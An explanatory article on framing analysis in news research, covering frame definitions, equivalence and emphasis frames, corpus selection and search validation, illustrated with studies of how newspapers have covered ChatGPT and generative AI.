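# Framing analysis of news about emerging technologies, and what it has found about generative AI

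## What a news frame is

Framing analysis is a method in communication research for studying which aspects of an issue journalists select and stress, and what judgement these choices encourage readers to make. The idea behind it developed separately in the sociology of everyday life and the psychology of choice. Media researchers have since applied it to coverage of nuclear power, election campaigns, biotechnology and the internet. In recent years many have studied coverage of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content from patterns in their training data. Much of this work concerns ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a kind of generative AI that engineers train first to continue text and then to follow instructions.

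Researchers begin a framing study by deciding what counts as a frame, and they disagree about this. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) mentions a 2001 review that listed at least seven definitions. Most studies of news define a frame, with some variation, as a pattern of selection and emphasis in a text that suggests how readers should understand and judge an issue.

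Suppose a university discloses that sixty first-year students used ChatGPT to write a history essay. One newspaper might open its report with this (invented) lead:

> The university disclosed on Tuesday that sixty first-year students had cheated on a history essay by having ChatGPT write it. Lecturers blamed a chatbot that can write a passable essay in seconds, called the episode a betrayal of honest classmates and asked the university to block it on campus.

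Another newspaper, working from the same disclosure, might open like this:

> Sixty first-year students turned to ChatGPT for a history essay that their department has set in the same words for nine years, the university disclosed on Tuesday. Student representatives blamed lecturers who reuse old questions, said the university had let its students down, and asked for oral exams and lessons in using the chatbot.

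Entman's short article *Framing* (1993), which became a standard reference for the field, lists four functions a frame can have. Each function is called a frame element, and both leads contain all four.

| Frame element | Cheating lead | Old-question lead |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Students hand in work that is not theirs | The university sets work that no longer tests anything |
| Causal interpretation | A chatbot that makes cheating quick | Lecturers who reuse their questions |
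| Moral evaluation | The students betrayed their classmates | The university let its students down |
| Recommended treatment | Block ChatGPT on campus | Hold oral exams and teach students to use the tool |

Every sentence in both leads could be accurate. The two newspapers report the same event and the same number of students, but their readers would differ on who or what is to blame and what should be done.

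### From Goffman to Entman

Scholars often credit the sociologist Erving Goffman with introducing the idea of frames, though Goffman credited the metaphor to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, as Reese (2001) notes in *Prologue--Framing public life*. In *Frame Analysis*, Goffman (1974) used "frames" to mean the basic tools people use to make sense of what goes on around them. A primary framework gives meaning to a scene that would otherwise have none, as when we understand two people hitting each other as having a fight. A keying gives an already meaningful event a different meaning, as when the two turn out to be actors rehearsing. A fabrication misleads somebody about what is happening, as when the two stage the fight so that a friend can empty the till.

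Goffman wrote about experience in general, and Anderson (2025), in *Between the Center and the Margins*, traces how his idea reached the study of news. Gaye Tuchman drew on Goffman in 1978 to explain how the organisation of news work turns random occurrences into news. Todd Gitlin, another sociologist, then looked for frames in the news stories themselves. His book *The Whole World Is Watching* (1980) is about Students for a Democratic Society, an American student movement that opposed the Vietnam War. According to the Japanese media researcher 烏谷 (2014), Gitlin concentrated on the New York Times and the television network CBS, and found that both covered the movement negatively throughout. Gitlin had once been the movement's president, so he could sometimes compare the reports with events he had taken part in.

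Gitlin described frames as "little tacit theories about what exists, what happens, and what matters". Journalists hold these theories mostly without noticing. Gitlin explained which theories they hold by hegemony, the process by which a ruling class's outlook becomes everybody's common sense. This explanation has held up less well than his method. Anderson reports that Gitlin later called the early approach "too intellectualized" and objected to research that demonstrates a skew in coverage and stops there. The same objection applies to a study that finds mostly business-friendly frames in AI news but offers no evidence about how they got there.

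Entman turned Gitlin's tacit theories into something analysts could look for systematically. In Entman's definition, writers frame an issue when they "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that advances a particular "problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation". Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers can make a point salient by placing it high in the story, repeating it, or tying it to a familiar cultural symbol.

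Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it singled out certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems. They blamed these events on communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

The Cold War example also shows that the four elements are functions within a single frame, rather than competing frames such as a "problem-definition frame" and a "moral-evaluation frame". They are easy to mistake for separate frames because a coder can tick them off one at a time. Suppose an analyst reports that 40 per cent of articles about ChatGPT carry "the causal frame" and 25 per cent "the moral frame". This coding would put both leads about the sixty students in the same categories, since both name a cause and pass a judgement, even though the leads differ in the content of the elements and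 how they fit together. Entman allowed that a frame in a given text may lack some of the four elements, that one sentence may perform several of these functions, and that many sentences perform none.

A frame also includes what the writer leaves out. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably to follow, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. In Reese's smaller example, a reporter who treats a protest march as a confrontation between police and marchers may omit the marchers' criticism of society because the confrontation frame makes it irrelevant, not because space is short. The cheating lead omits the age of the essay question in the same way. An analyst who codes only what is on the page will miss such omissions unless other articles on the same event show what a reporter could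 have included.

Researchers use the term "framing devices" for the visible signs of a frame, such as metaphors, catchphrases, examples, descriptions, images, headlines and quotations. "Cheated" is a framing device in the cheating lead, and "word for word, for nine years" is one in the old-question lead. In *The Constructionist Approach to Framing*, Van Gorp (2007) separates these devices from the reasoning that connects them (who caused the problem, what follows from it) and observes that writers often leave the reasoning implicit. One strong device can be enough for readers to supply the rest.

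### Topic, tone and agenda-setting

Several things in a spreadsheet can be mistaken for frames, most commonly the topic, meaning what an article is about. Both leads have the topic "ChatGPT in universities". Van Gorp shows that topic and frame are independent, using news about new reception centres for asylum seekers. Journalists can present the same centre as proof of misgovernment, a gathering of suspicious strangers, a sign of hospitality, an opportunity for the neighbourhood, a shelter for innocent victims, or a nuisance in a badly chosen place. The same frame can also be used for different topics, as when the innocent victim is the central figure in stories about domestic violence.

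A list of "frames" in AI coverage that runs education, jobs, copyright and regulation is therefore a list of topics. It shows what journalists wrote about, but not whether they thought students, companies or governments were at fault. A quick check for a topic is whether two articles could share the label and still disagree about the cause and the remedy. Reese adds that a stance is not enough to make a frame either. Protesters' wish to change a law is a stance, whereas the idea that the abortion debate is a confrontation is a frame, because it organises how a reporter sees successive rallies.

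Tone, which many studies call sentiment, is how positive or negative a text is. Both leads are gloomy, and a program that scores emotional words would probably rate them about the same, but the cheating lead presents ChatGPT as the culprit and the old-question lead presents it as a tool worth learning. A cheerful article could carry the cheating frame if the reporter congratulated the university on catching the cheaters and urged others to block the chatbot. Entman complained that coders often add up the positive and negative messages and treat the total as the text's meaning, without asking which messages stand out or how they connect.

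Agenda-setting is the effect of how much coverage an issue gets. When newspapers run many prominent stories on ChatGPT, readers come to regard it as important. A monthly count of articles that mention ChatGPT measures its place on the agenda. In *News framing*, de Vreese (2005) writes that agenda-setting theory concerns the salience of issues, while framing concerns how journalists present them. Some researchers regard framing as an extension of agenda-setting because both work through salience, and critics of emphasis framing stress that overlap.

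### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

The psychological branch of the field goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their best-known experiment, they told participants that an imaginary disease would probably kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. Under programme A, 200 people would live. Under programme B, there was a one-third chance that all 600 would live and a two-thirds chance that nobody would. Other participants read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths instead of lives saved. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

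A and C are the same programme, since 200 of the 600 people survive if 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, which saves 200 people on average (⅓ × 600), as many as the sure option. Entman reports that among those who read about lives saved, 72 per cent chose the sure programme and 28 per cent the gamble. Among those who read about deaths, 22 per cent chose the sure programme and 78 per cent the gamble. Support for the same policy was fifty percentage points lower when the wording described deaths instead of survivors.

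These are equivalence frames, which are different wordings of logically identical information. For example, one newspaper might report a chatbot's exam result as "nine answers in ten correct" while another reports it as "one answer in ten wrong".

An emphasis frame is a looser kind of frame that stresses some considerations about an issue over others, and the information may differ from version to version. Lecheler and de Vreese (2019), in *News Framing Effects*, describe a much-copied experiment that Nelson, Oxley and Clawson published in 1997. Participants who saw a local news story that presented a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a question of free speech expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who saw a story that presented it as a disruption of public order. Arithmetic can't convert one version into the other, because free speech and public order are different considerations that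 point to different conclusions. The two leads about the sixty students are also emphasis frames, and one contains a fact, the nine-year-old question, that the other lacks.

### Generic and issue-specific frames

Researchers also distinguish generic frames, which can occur in news on any issue, from issue-specific frames, which apply to one issue or technology. In 2000, Semetko and Valkenburg named five of the most common generic frames: conflict, human interest, attribution of responsibility, morality and economic consequences. In news about the American budget deficit, Jasperson and colleagues found issue-specific frames that they labelled "talk", "fight", "impasse" and "crisis".

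Generic frames make it possible to compare news across countries and topics on the same scale. de Vreese illustrates this with evening television news in Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands around the launch of the euro in January 1999. Coders answered yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether it reflected disagreement between parties or mentioned costs, and the researchers averaged the answers into scores from 0 to 1. In Danish political and economic news overall, conflict scored 0.43 and economic consequences 0.24. In Danish stories about the euro's introduction, conflict fell to 0.19 and economic consequences rose to 0.37. The Dutch scores shifted in the same direction, but in British euro stories conflict still scored slightly higher than economic consequences. Each country had only 13 to 18 euro stories, so these results are no more than indications.

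Issue-specific frames capture detail that a general scale cannot, but they make studies harder to compare. De Vreese quotes Hertog and McLeod, who criticize the habit of inventing a new set of frames for every study because it makes it too easy for researchers to find what they are looking for. Even so, according to Lecheler and de Vreese, Jörg Matthes found that 78 per cent of studies of frames in media content used issue-specific frames and 22 per cent used generic ones.

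For AI news the trade looks like this. With generic frames an analyst can ask whether ChatGPT gets more conflict coverage than earlier technologies did, or more in France than in India. But "economic consequences" will hold both a story about layoffs and a story about a stock-market boom. Issue-specific frames keep the two apart, and then the analyst has no figures for other technologies to set beside them. (A middle course is to adapt the frame lists that earlier researchers drew up for nuclear power and biotechnology.)

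Van Gorp questions whether conflict and human interest are frames at all. Knowing that journalists covered the handover of Hong Kong as a conflict tells us little unless we also know how they covered the conflict. Chinese media used the myth of the Chinese nation as one family and blamed Western imperialists, which gives the story a cause and a judgement. Van Gorp seems right if we use Entman's definition, because "OpenAI clashes with regulator" is a conflict story whichever side the writer blames. A study that uses only generic frames describes journalistic formats, and its researchers should probably say so.

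Shanto Iyengar's pair of frames raises the same problem. An episodic frame presents an issue through a particular event or case, and a thematic frame sets it in a general context. Iyengar examined how American television networks covered poverty, crime and unemployment between 1981 and 1986 and found that the coverage was heavily episodic. The difference can change whom people hold responsible. In Iyengar's research on terrorism coverage, as Cacciatore and colleagues describe it, people who saw stories about isolated incidents tended to blame the individual terrorists. People who saw stories that set terrorism in its political context more often placed responsibility elsewhere and favoured social reform. A profile of one illustrator who has lost clients to image generators is episodic, and a report on commissions across the whole trade is thematic. Coding the distinction takes some care because,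 as Iyengar conceded, very few stories were purely one or the other, and most only leaned towards one.

### Frames on the page and frames in the head

Researchers use the word "frame" both for a pattern in a text and for a structure in somebody's mind. Lecheler and de Vreese quote the political scientists Kinder and Sanders, who wrote that frames "lead a double life". Van Gorp recommends keeping "frame" for the patterns that a culture shares and calling the mental structures schemata, meaning organised clusters of knowledge that each person builds up from experience. This advice is useful at least because it helps keep analysts from inferring one from the other. A lecturer and a student may read the same cheating lead, and the student, who has answered that very essay question, may fill in the missing nine years and reject the lead's interpretation. Entman also warned that finding a frame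 in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. If "threat" is the most common frame in a corpus (the set of articles a study analyses), the analyst has learned something about newspapers, but would need a survey or an experiment to find out whether the public is afraid.

De Vreese treats framing as a process with a production end and a reception end. Frame-building, at the production end, is the process by which sources, journalists and events bring frames into the news. Pressures inside the newsroom, such as editorial policy and ideas of what makes news, and outside it, such as politicians and social movements, shape this process. A framing effect, at the reception end, is a change in a reader's judgement caused by how an issue is presented. A content analysis examines only the articles, so it cannot by itself show how the frames got there or how they affect readers.

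Frame-building gets much less attention than the rest. Lecheler and de Vreese cite a count by Porismita Borah in which only about 2 per cent of published framing studies dealt with it. One difficulty is that journalists report other people's frames as well as their own. Van Gorp distinguishes framing by the media from framing through the media. In the cheating lead, the moral judgement and the remedy both come from lecturers, so the frame is arguably theirs. Van Gorp would still count much of it as the newspaper's, because a journalist chose to quote the lecturers and where in the story to do it.

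### The dispute over emphasis framing

Most framing studies of news examine emphasis frames, and Cacciatore and colleagues think this has made the concept of framing nearly meaningless. They trace much of the problem to Entman's definition, which is based on selection and salience and, in their view, lets a researcher call almost any difference between two messages a difference in framing.

Cacciatore and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between accessibility and applicability. Suppose someone reads a dozen stories about cheating with ChatGPT. When a pollster later asks about AI in schools, cheating comes to mind quickly. This is accessibility, the mechanism behind agenda-setting and priming (the effect of prominent issues on the standards by which people judge other things). It should work to some degree on anyone who reads the stories. Applicability depends on whether the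 way information is presented fits a schema the reader already has. If it does, the reader interprets the information through that schema. A reader without a matching schema is unaffected. Cacciatore and colleagues hold that framing, properly understood, works by applicability. Researchers who define frames by salience cannot tell which mechanism produced their results, and they will tend to overestimate how widely framing works.

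Persuasion is the other confound. People who read about free speech and people who read about public order have received different arguments, and one argument may be better. The disease problem rules out that explanation because its content is constant. So the three want researchers to stop using "framing" as a catch-all, to say whether they mean equivalence or emphasis, and to rebuild the field around equivalence. They include images as well as wording in equivalence, citing an experiment in which Bailenson and colleagues blended viewers' own facial features into photographs of hypothetical candidates. Viewers did not notice, and liked those candidates better. A comparable test for AI news would keep an article's text fixed and swap a picture of a humanoid robot for one of an office worker. The article classes Iyengar's own distinction between episodic and thematic framing as emphasis.

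Critics reply that equivalence frames have little to do with what journalists do. Lecheler and de Vreese call the proposal to limit framing to them "too narrow" and agree with D'Angelo and Shaw that it picks the type of frame furthest from journalism. De Vreese had already argued that most political and social issues do not reduce to two identical scenarios. Oil drilling can be a story about petrol prices, jobs, the environment or dependence on foreign energy, and rewording cannot turn one of these into another. Lecheler and de Vreese do share the frustration with careless use of the term, and they admit that pairs as far apart as free speech and public order may strain the psychology of framing. They are more interested in frames such as conflict and economic consequences, which journalists apply to many issues and which, they think, change the information less. Van Gorp questions the status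 of these generic frames, so this compromise is also open to dispute.

A study of AI news that used only equivalence frames would have very little to code. An analyst could look for test scores and error rates that one outlet reports as successes and another as failures. That comparison would be clean, but it would miss whether ChatGPT appears as a cheating aid, a threat to jobs or a business opportunity, which is what most people who commission such a study want to know. Emphasis frames capture these differences, and there is no realistic alternative for describing coverage, but they make effects harder to explain. If people who read the cheating lead go on to favour a ban, the frame, the missing fact about the old question and the persuasive force of the lecturers' complaint are all possible reasons, and an experimenter has to design the study to separate them.

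The remaining problem is that frames are often defined loosely, and the critics' point here applies to analysts of AI coverage too. Cacciatore and colleagues criticise studies whose researchers derive new categories from each set of articles, or let software cluster the words and call the clusters frames, with little thought about how an audience would respond to them. Cappella and Jamieson proposed four tests that help, cited by de Vreese. A frame must have identifiable conceptual and linguistic features, journalists must commonly use it, coders must be able to tell it reliably from other frames, and other people must recognise it, so that it isn't just a product of the researcher's imagination. The cheating frame would probably pass all four, but a category called "innovation", into which a coder might put product launches, national pride and rising share prices, would probably fail the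 third. The analyst would do better to split it and write down what problem, cause, judgement and remedy each part implies.

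## Selecting the articles to study

The way an analyst collects articles can determine how common the cheating frame appears to be. Both leads about the sixty students mention ChatGPT and a chatbot, but neither contains the term "AI". If the rest of each story doesn't use the term either, a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" will miss both stories, and the study will undercount the coverage of cheating.

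Three studies of AI news describe their article selection in enough detail to follow. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared newspapers in four world regions. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) looked for frames in British news about generative AI.

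| | Ryazanov and colleagues | Piper and Pearman | Graves-Sandriman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of articles | Google, one site at a time | Factiva, a commercial news database | Lexis+, a commercial news database |
| Outlets | 18 free news sites from the US, UK and India | 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East | UK national and regional newspapers and news sites |
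| Search words | AI, ChatGPT, machine learning | "artificial intelligence" or "AI" | "generative AI", "gen-AI" or "generative artificial intelligence", in the headline or lead |
| Dates | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | 1 January 2022 to 9 September 2024 | Up to 31 December 2023 |
| Retrieved | 15,539 | 48,201 | 320 |
| Kept | 6,055 | 8,924 on AI, plus 4,000 for comparison | 240 |

### The question and the outlets

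A study of how the media have presented ChatGPT can examine what journalists wrote or what most people read. Ryazanov and colleagues wanted to study the news that reaches the broad public, so they began with a list of 25 heavily visited news sites from Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, and removed the ones that require a subscription. This excluded the New York Times and the Washington Post and left outlets such as the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and People. They concede that paywalled papers may shape high-level debate about AI as much as the free sites do, or more.

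When a study pools articles from several outlets, the outlets that supply the most articles have the most weight. The Wall Street Journal, a business newspaper, supplied 1,112 (39 per cent) of the 2,832 North American articles on AI in Piper and Pearman's study. The regional difference they report persisted when they left out each newspaper in turn.

The mix of outlets can also change over time. Forbes had the most AI coverage of the 18 free sites before ChatGPT, while only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles date from before the launch. A change in that corpus's language after the launch could therefore come partly from new outlets taking up the subject, rather than from outlets changing how they wrote. Comparing each outlet's articles from before and after the launch would help to separate these two effects.

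Most earlier researchers studied elite newspapers. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, the New York Times was the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive studies. That choice makes sense for an analyst interested in what policymakers read, but one newsroom is a narrow base for statements about "the media". In one sample of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets, a single journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200.

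Recent studies still rely on a small number of newspapers. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT got hyped, takes its newspaper material from the New York Times alone. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a comparison of the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil in which one newspaper represents each country. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined three prominent American dailies and found their tone more cautious than hyped. That finding may well not hold for tabloids. The subtitle specifies "US elite news media", but people citing the result could easily omit this.

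Language narrows the field further. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies and found that 23 dealt only with English-language media and 31 included the United States or Britain. Even studies of several countries may use only English-language articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries, including India, Israel and South Africa, but only through articles in English, so its Israeli part leaves out the Hebrew press. Piper and Pearman's Chinese outlets are the South China Morning Post and China Daily, which publish in English for partly foreign readers, so their results can't be taken to represent what people in China read about AI.

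Lexis+ also provides only the text of articles, which Graves-Sandriman acknowledges rules out analysing images. A coder would see no difference between two newspapers that ran the same story with different pictures. Only four of Sanguinetti's 55 studies analysed images.

Graves-Sandriman also excluded broadcast transcripts. The Center for Research Libraries' *Broadcast News Transcripts in Academic News Databases* compares six databases that carry them, but transcripts lack the pictures. Sanguinetti left out studies that looked only at social media, so the review does not show how many of those exist. A study of news sites misses the headlines people read in a feed and never click on.

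### What the database returns

Ryazanov and colleagues ran 54 Google searches from the United States, using three search words on each of 18 sites. Google's results vary somewhat by region, and the researchers mention signs that it favours recent pages. They collected the data around June 2023, so a preference for recent pages would have returned too few articles from the months before ChatGPT and exaggerated the growth in coverage. They report a more than sixfold rise in monthly articles and judge that such biases do not seriously damage the dataset. Some distortion probably wouldn't account for a rise that large, but the exact multiple is less reliable. Counting the articles in a few outlets' own archives for one early month and one late month would show how much Google left out.

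Commercial databases can miss stories that newspapers take from news agencies. Pacific Standard's *The Blind Spot of Search Engines* reports a 2008 study in which Bruce Bimber and David Weaver searched for news about nanotechnology. At the time, LexisNexis left out the agency stories that newspapers printed, although it held them separately under the agencies' names. Compared with Google News, it missed more than half of the nanotechnology stories in major papers. An analyst using such a database could wrongly conclude that regional newspapers ignored ChatGPT if they covered it mainly through Reuters stories.

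News databases also gain and lose articles as their contracts with publishers begin and end, so the same search may return a different number a few months later. The analyst should record the exact search string, the outlets and the date of the search, and should repeat the search before relying on small differences in article counts.

### Search words and dates

Graves-Sandriman's search covered an archive that goes back to 1970, but the earliest article it returned is from 13 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT became public. British newspapers did cover ChatGPT in between. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a study by Roe and Perkins of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. The gap almost certainly comes from the search words. Journalists wrote about "ChatGPT" or "an AI chatbot" before "generative AI" became common, and the search misses articles that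 name only the product, even if they discuss the technology at length.

This could affect the frames a study finds. A third of Graves-Sandriman's articles contain wording that presents AI as mainstream, and a sample that began in December 2022 might have had less of it. Reports on pupils cheating with ChatGPT may also be scarce, because reporters can easily cover that story without using the phrase "generative AI". Adding product names to the search would recover many of these articles, but it would bias the corpus towards the products on the list. For "ChatGPT" the bias may be tolerable, since on most of the 18 free sites between half and three quarters of the AI articles published after its launch mention it.

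Requiring the search words to appear in the headline or lead excludes articles that mention AI in passing, but also some that take up the subject only later. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) uses only headlines, 1,682 of them from ten European and American newspapers. Headlines are easy to collect and compare, but they rarely have room for all four frame elements. A headline about the sixty students, for example, would probably name the problem and leave out the oral exams.

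The dates a study covers set the baseline for measuring change. Ryazanov and colleagues' "before" period begins in mid-2022, when image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were already drawing attention. Sanguinetti points out that a longer, quieter baseline would make the rise after ChatGPT look even larger. It could also change what looks new. Stories about AI art, for example, would count as part of the change if the corpus started in 2019 instead of 2022.

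### Duplicates and irrelevant articles

Ryazanov and colleagues removed 132 pages in other languages, 4,827 full or near duplicates, and 4,525 pages that did not mention AI in the body of the article (the term might appear only in the page's code, for example). That left 6,055 articles, 209 of which mention ChatGPT but not AI.

Some of the duplicates were the same page found under two search words, and these can simply be removed. Others were stories that a site had republished under a new headline, or that MSN, which has no news editors of its own, had taken from elsewhere. Removing these changes what the study measures. If thirty regional newspapers print one agency story about an AI pioneer's warning, a study of what journalists write should count it once, while a study of what readers saw should count it thirty times, and the share of "threat" frames may differ a good deal between the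 two. The count also depends on the rule for spotting duplicates. If the first fifty words must match, a story with a new opening paragraph counts as a new article.

Researchers must then decide which articles are really about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues could be lenient because they analysed only the sentences that mention AI or ChatGPT. Piper and Pearman analysed whole articles, so passing mentions of AI would have distorted their results more. Their search had also caught stories about the airline Air India. They tried four ways of filtering with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. The best was to ask the model for an article's three central topics and keep the article if AI was among them. This cut the set from 48,201 articles to 8,924.

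### Testing the search and the filter

*Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006), which used cancer news as its example, proposed judging a search by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant articles that the search retrieves. Measuring either requires someone to read a sample of articles and decide which are relevant.

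In an invented sample of 100 articles, a human reader judges 60 relevant. The filter picks 58, and 50 of those are among the reader's 60.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter picks | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Filter rejects | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Precision is 50/58, or 0.86, and recall is 50/60, or 0.83. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 50 / (58 + 60), or about 0.85. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of two numbers than an ordinary average is, so a filter with very low recall gets a low F1 score even if its precision is high. An F1 score should be compared with a baseline, because simply keeping all 100 articles gives a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75.

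Piper and Pearman also report 0.85, but theirs is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for AI articles and the F1 for the rest, giving more weight to the larger class. In the invented sample, the F1 for the rejected class is 2 × 32 / (42 + 40), or 0.78, and the weighted F1 is 0.82.

The difference grows when relevant articles are scarce, and Piper and Pearman's filter kept fewer than one article in five. In a hypothetical sample of 100 articles, 20 of them relevant, a filter might keep 19, of which 12 are relevant. More than a third of the articles kept would then be about something else, and the F1 for AI articles would be only 0.62. The F1 for the other class would be 0.91, because most irrelevant articles are easy to reject, and the weighted average would be 0.85. Piper and Pearman's filter may have done much better than this, but the weighted figure alone can't rule out such a result,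 and they tested the filter on only 100 articles. Precision and recall for the AI class would have been more informative.

Irrelevant articles of this kind change results. *Noise Pollution* compares two searches for climate news in 56 online outlets. A simple search for "climate change" or "global warming" and their variants returned 97,828 articles, but only 57 per cent of a hand-checked sample of 500 were mainly about climate change. A tested search, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83, returned 45,532. Overall trends in coverage looked similar, but the global peak moved from January to June 2017 with the tested search. The researchers also ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups words by how they occur together. With the simple search, 66 per cent of the topics had little to do with climate change, compared with 31 per cent with the tested search.

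The same team reviewed 105 automated studies that had collected texts using search words, and only 12 per cent reported any measure of how well the words worked.

The checking isn't especially hard. Völker, Hirschauer and colleagues (2025), in *Search term validation in agricultural economics*, went through it for German news about animal welfare on farms:

1. Write a deliberately broad search and draw a random sample of what it returns.
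2. Write down what makes an article relevant, and have several people apply these rules independently until they agree.
3. Adjust the search words, calculating precision and recall after each change, until both exceed a threshold set in advance (here 0.8).
4. Test the final search on a fresh sample.

Reading an article took about three minutes, so each coder spent about five hours on 100 articles. The final search had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for a search that a researcher made up on the spot. Searches written with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both since superseded, scored 0.60 and 0.27, mostly because they missed relevant articles.

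Both teams measured recall against articles that their own broad search had found, so any articles that search missed couldn't lower the score. A search for "AI" could reach a recall of 0.95 by this method and still miss every story that says only "ChatGPT". To find such stories, the analyst has to look outside the search, for instance by reading everything a newspaper published on a few chosen days.

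### The comparison set

If 40 per cent of a newspaper's AI articles are negative, researchers need to compare them with its other articles to tell whether the paper covers AI more negatively than other subjects. Piper and Pearman therefore drew a comparison set of 4,000 articles at random, 1,000 from each region, from those their filter had rejected. North American outlets were more negative in both sets, so the researchers attributed much of the gap to the region's news style rather than to fear of AI.

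Rejected articles are a convenient comparison set because they come from the same outlets and the same search. But they differ from ordinary news because each matched a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Many mention the technology in passing, and the Indian part may contain a good many about Air India. The set also includes relevant articles that the filter rejected by mistake. In the invented sample with 20 relevant articles, 8 of the 81 rejected ones were about AI. At that rate, a comparison set of 4,000 would contain roughly 400 articles about AI. These errors make the two sets look more alike than they are.

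Piper and Pearman measured tone by asking the models how each story represented AI, and they asked the same question about the comparison articles. This is a further problem because the question has no sensible answer for a story about Air India. For a story that mentions AI only in passing, the answer doesn't measure the general mood of the news. Asking about the tone of the whole article in both sets would have tested Piper and Pearman's explanation more directly.

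In their abstract, Piper and Pearman describe all 12,924 articles as being about AI, but they chose 4,000 of them because the filter had classified AI as not a central topic. The number to cite for the size of their AI corpus is therefore 8,924.

The right comparison depends on the claim. To test whether AI news is unusually negative, a random sample of everything the same outlets published in the same weeks would be better than rejected articles. To test whether journalists treat generative AI differently from earlier technologies, the analyst needs news about an earlier technology. Graves-Sandriman collected 248 articles on big data for this purpose, but those go back to 2011, while the generative AI articles all come from 2023. Some of the differences between the two sets may therefore reflect changes in British journalism over that period. An analyst could check this by comparing only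 articles from 2023, if enough of the big data ones are that recent.

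## Deriving a set of frames for a new technology

After collecting the articles, the analyst needs a list of frames to look for in them. In a deductive study, the list comes from earlier research, and the analyst checks each article against it. In an inductive study, the analyst reads the articles first and builds the list from them. Several of the lists that researchers now apply deductively each began as an inductive reading of a single controversy.

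### Three ready-made lists

| List | Drawn up for | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Semetko and Valkenburg (2000) | News in general | Attribution of responsibility, conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality |
| Nisbet and Scheufele (2009) | Debates about science policy | Social progress, economic development, morality and ethics, scientific uncertainty, Pandora's box, public accountability, middle way, conflict and strategy |
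| Weaver, Lively and Bimber (2009) | News about nanotechnology | Progress, regulation, conflict, generic risk |

Semetko and Valkenburg, in *Framing European Politics*, looked for their five frames in 2,601 newspaper stories and 1,522 television stories from around the Amsterdam meetings of European heads of state in 1997. Attribution of responsibility was the most common, followed by conflict, economic consequences, human interest and morality. The frames came from earlier research, some of which began with audiences. De Vreese's *News framing* describes how Neuman, Just and Crigler (1992) worked out frames from interviews with the public about current affairs, then found the same frames in the news.

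The two leads about the sixty students are nearly the same when coded with this list. Both hold somebody responsible, and both contain a reproach, one of the things de Vreese's coders looked for under conflict. Neither mentions financial losses or gains, which the coders looked for under economic consequences.

The eight frames for science debates are more specific than the generic frames. "Pandora's box", also known as Frankenstein's monster or runaway science, presents a technology as threatening consequences that nobody can control. "Public accountability" concerns whether research and policy serve the public or a special interest. The "middle way" is a third path between polarised positions. A coder would probably file the cheating lead under morality and ethics and the old-question lead under public accountability, since students accuse an institution of failing them. This separates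 the two leads better than the generic frames do, though the fit is loose. The four nanotechnology frames work less well here, because the cheating lead might count as generic risk and the old-question lead as conflict, and neither label covers the accusation.

Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, warns against confusing these frames with policy positions. Opponents of American climate legislation used the economic frame to warn of ruinous costs, and supporters later used it to promise "green jobs". Two articles can therefore share one of Nisbet's frames and recommend opposite things, so the quick check for topics (whether two articles under one label could disagree about cause and remedy) is too strict for this list. The economic frame still limits the argument to whether a policy makes economic sense, whereas a topic such as climate change doesn't specify what the argument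 is about. An analyst who uses the eight frames should record separately whether each article is for or against the policy.

### The nuclear power packages

Nisbet traces the list back to the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, whose 1989 study examined the American debate over nuclear power. They called what they found interpretive packages, each with a central organising idea that suggests what is at issue and a set of framing devices that bring the idea to mind. The ideas and devices below come from Nisbet's account of the nuclear debate, and the AI phrases in the last column are invented examples.

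| Package | Organising idea | Devices in the nuclear debate | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | The technology brings growth and a better life | "Atoms for peace", "electricity too cheap to meter" | "A private tutor for every child" |
| Public accountability | The industry serves itself and escapes control | "Powerful special interest" | "Nobody voted for OpenAI" |
| Not cost-effective | The technology doesn't pay | The phrase itself, from the Union of Concerned Scientists | "Billions in, pennies out" |
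| Runaway technology | People can no longer control what they have made | Frankenstein's monster, a *Time* cover reading "Nuclear Nightmare" | "The genie is out of the bottle" |

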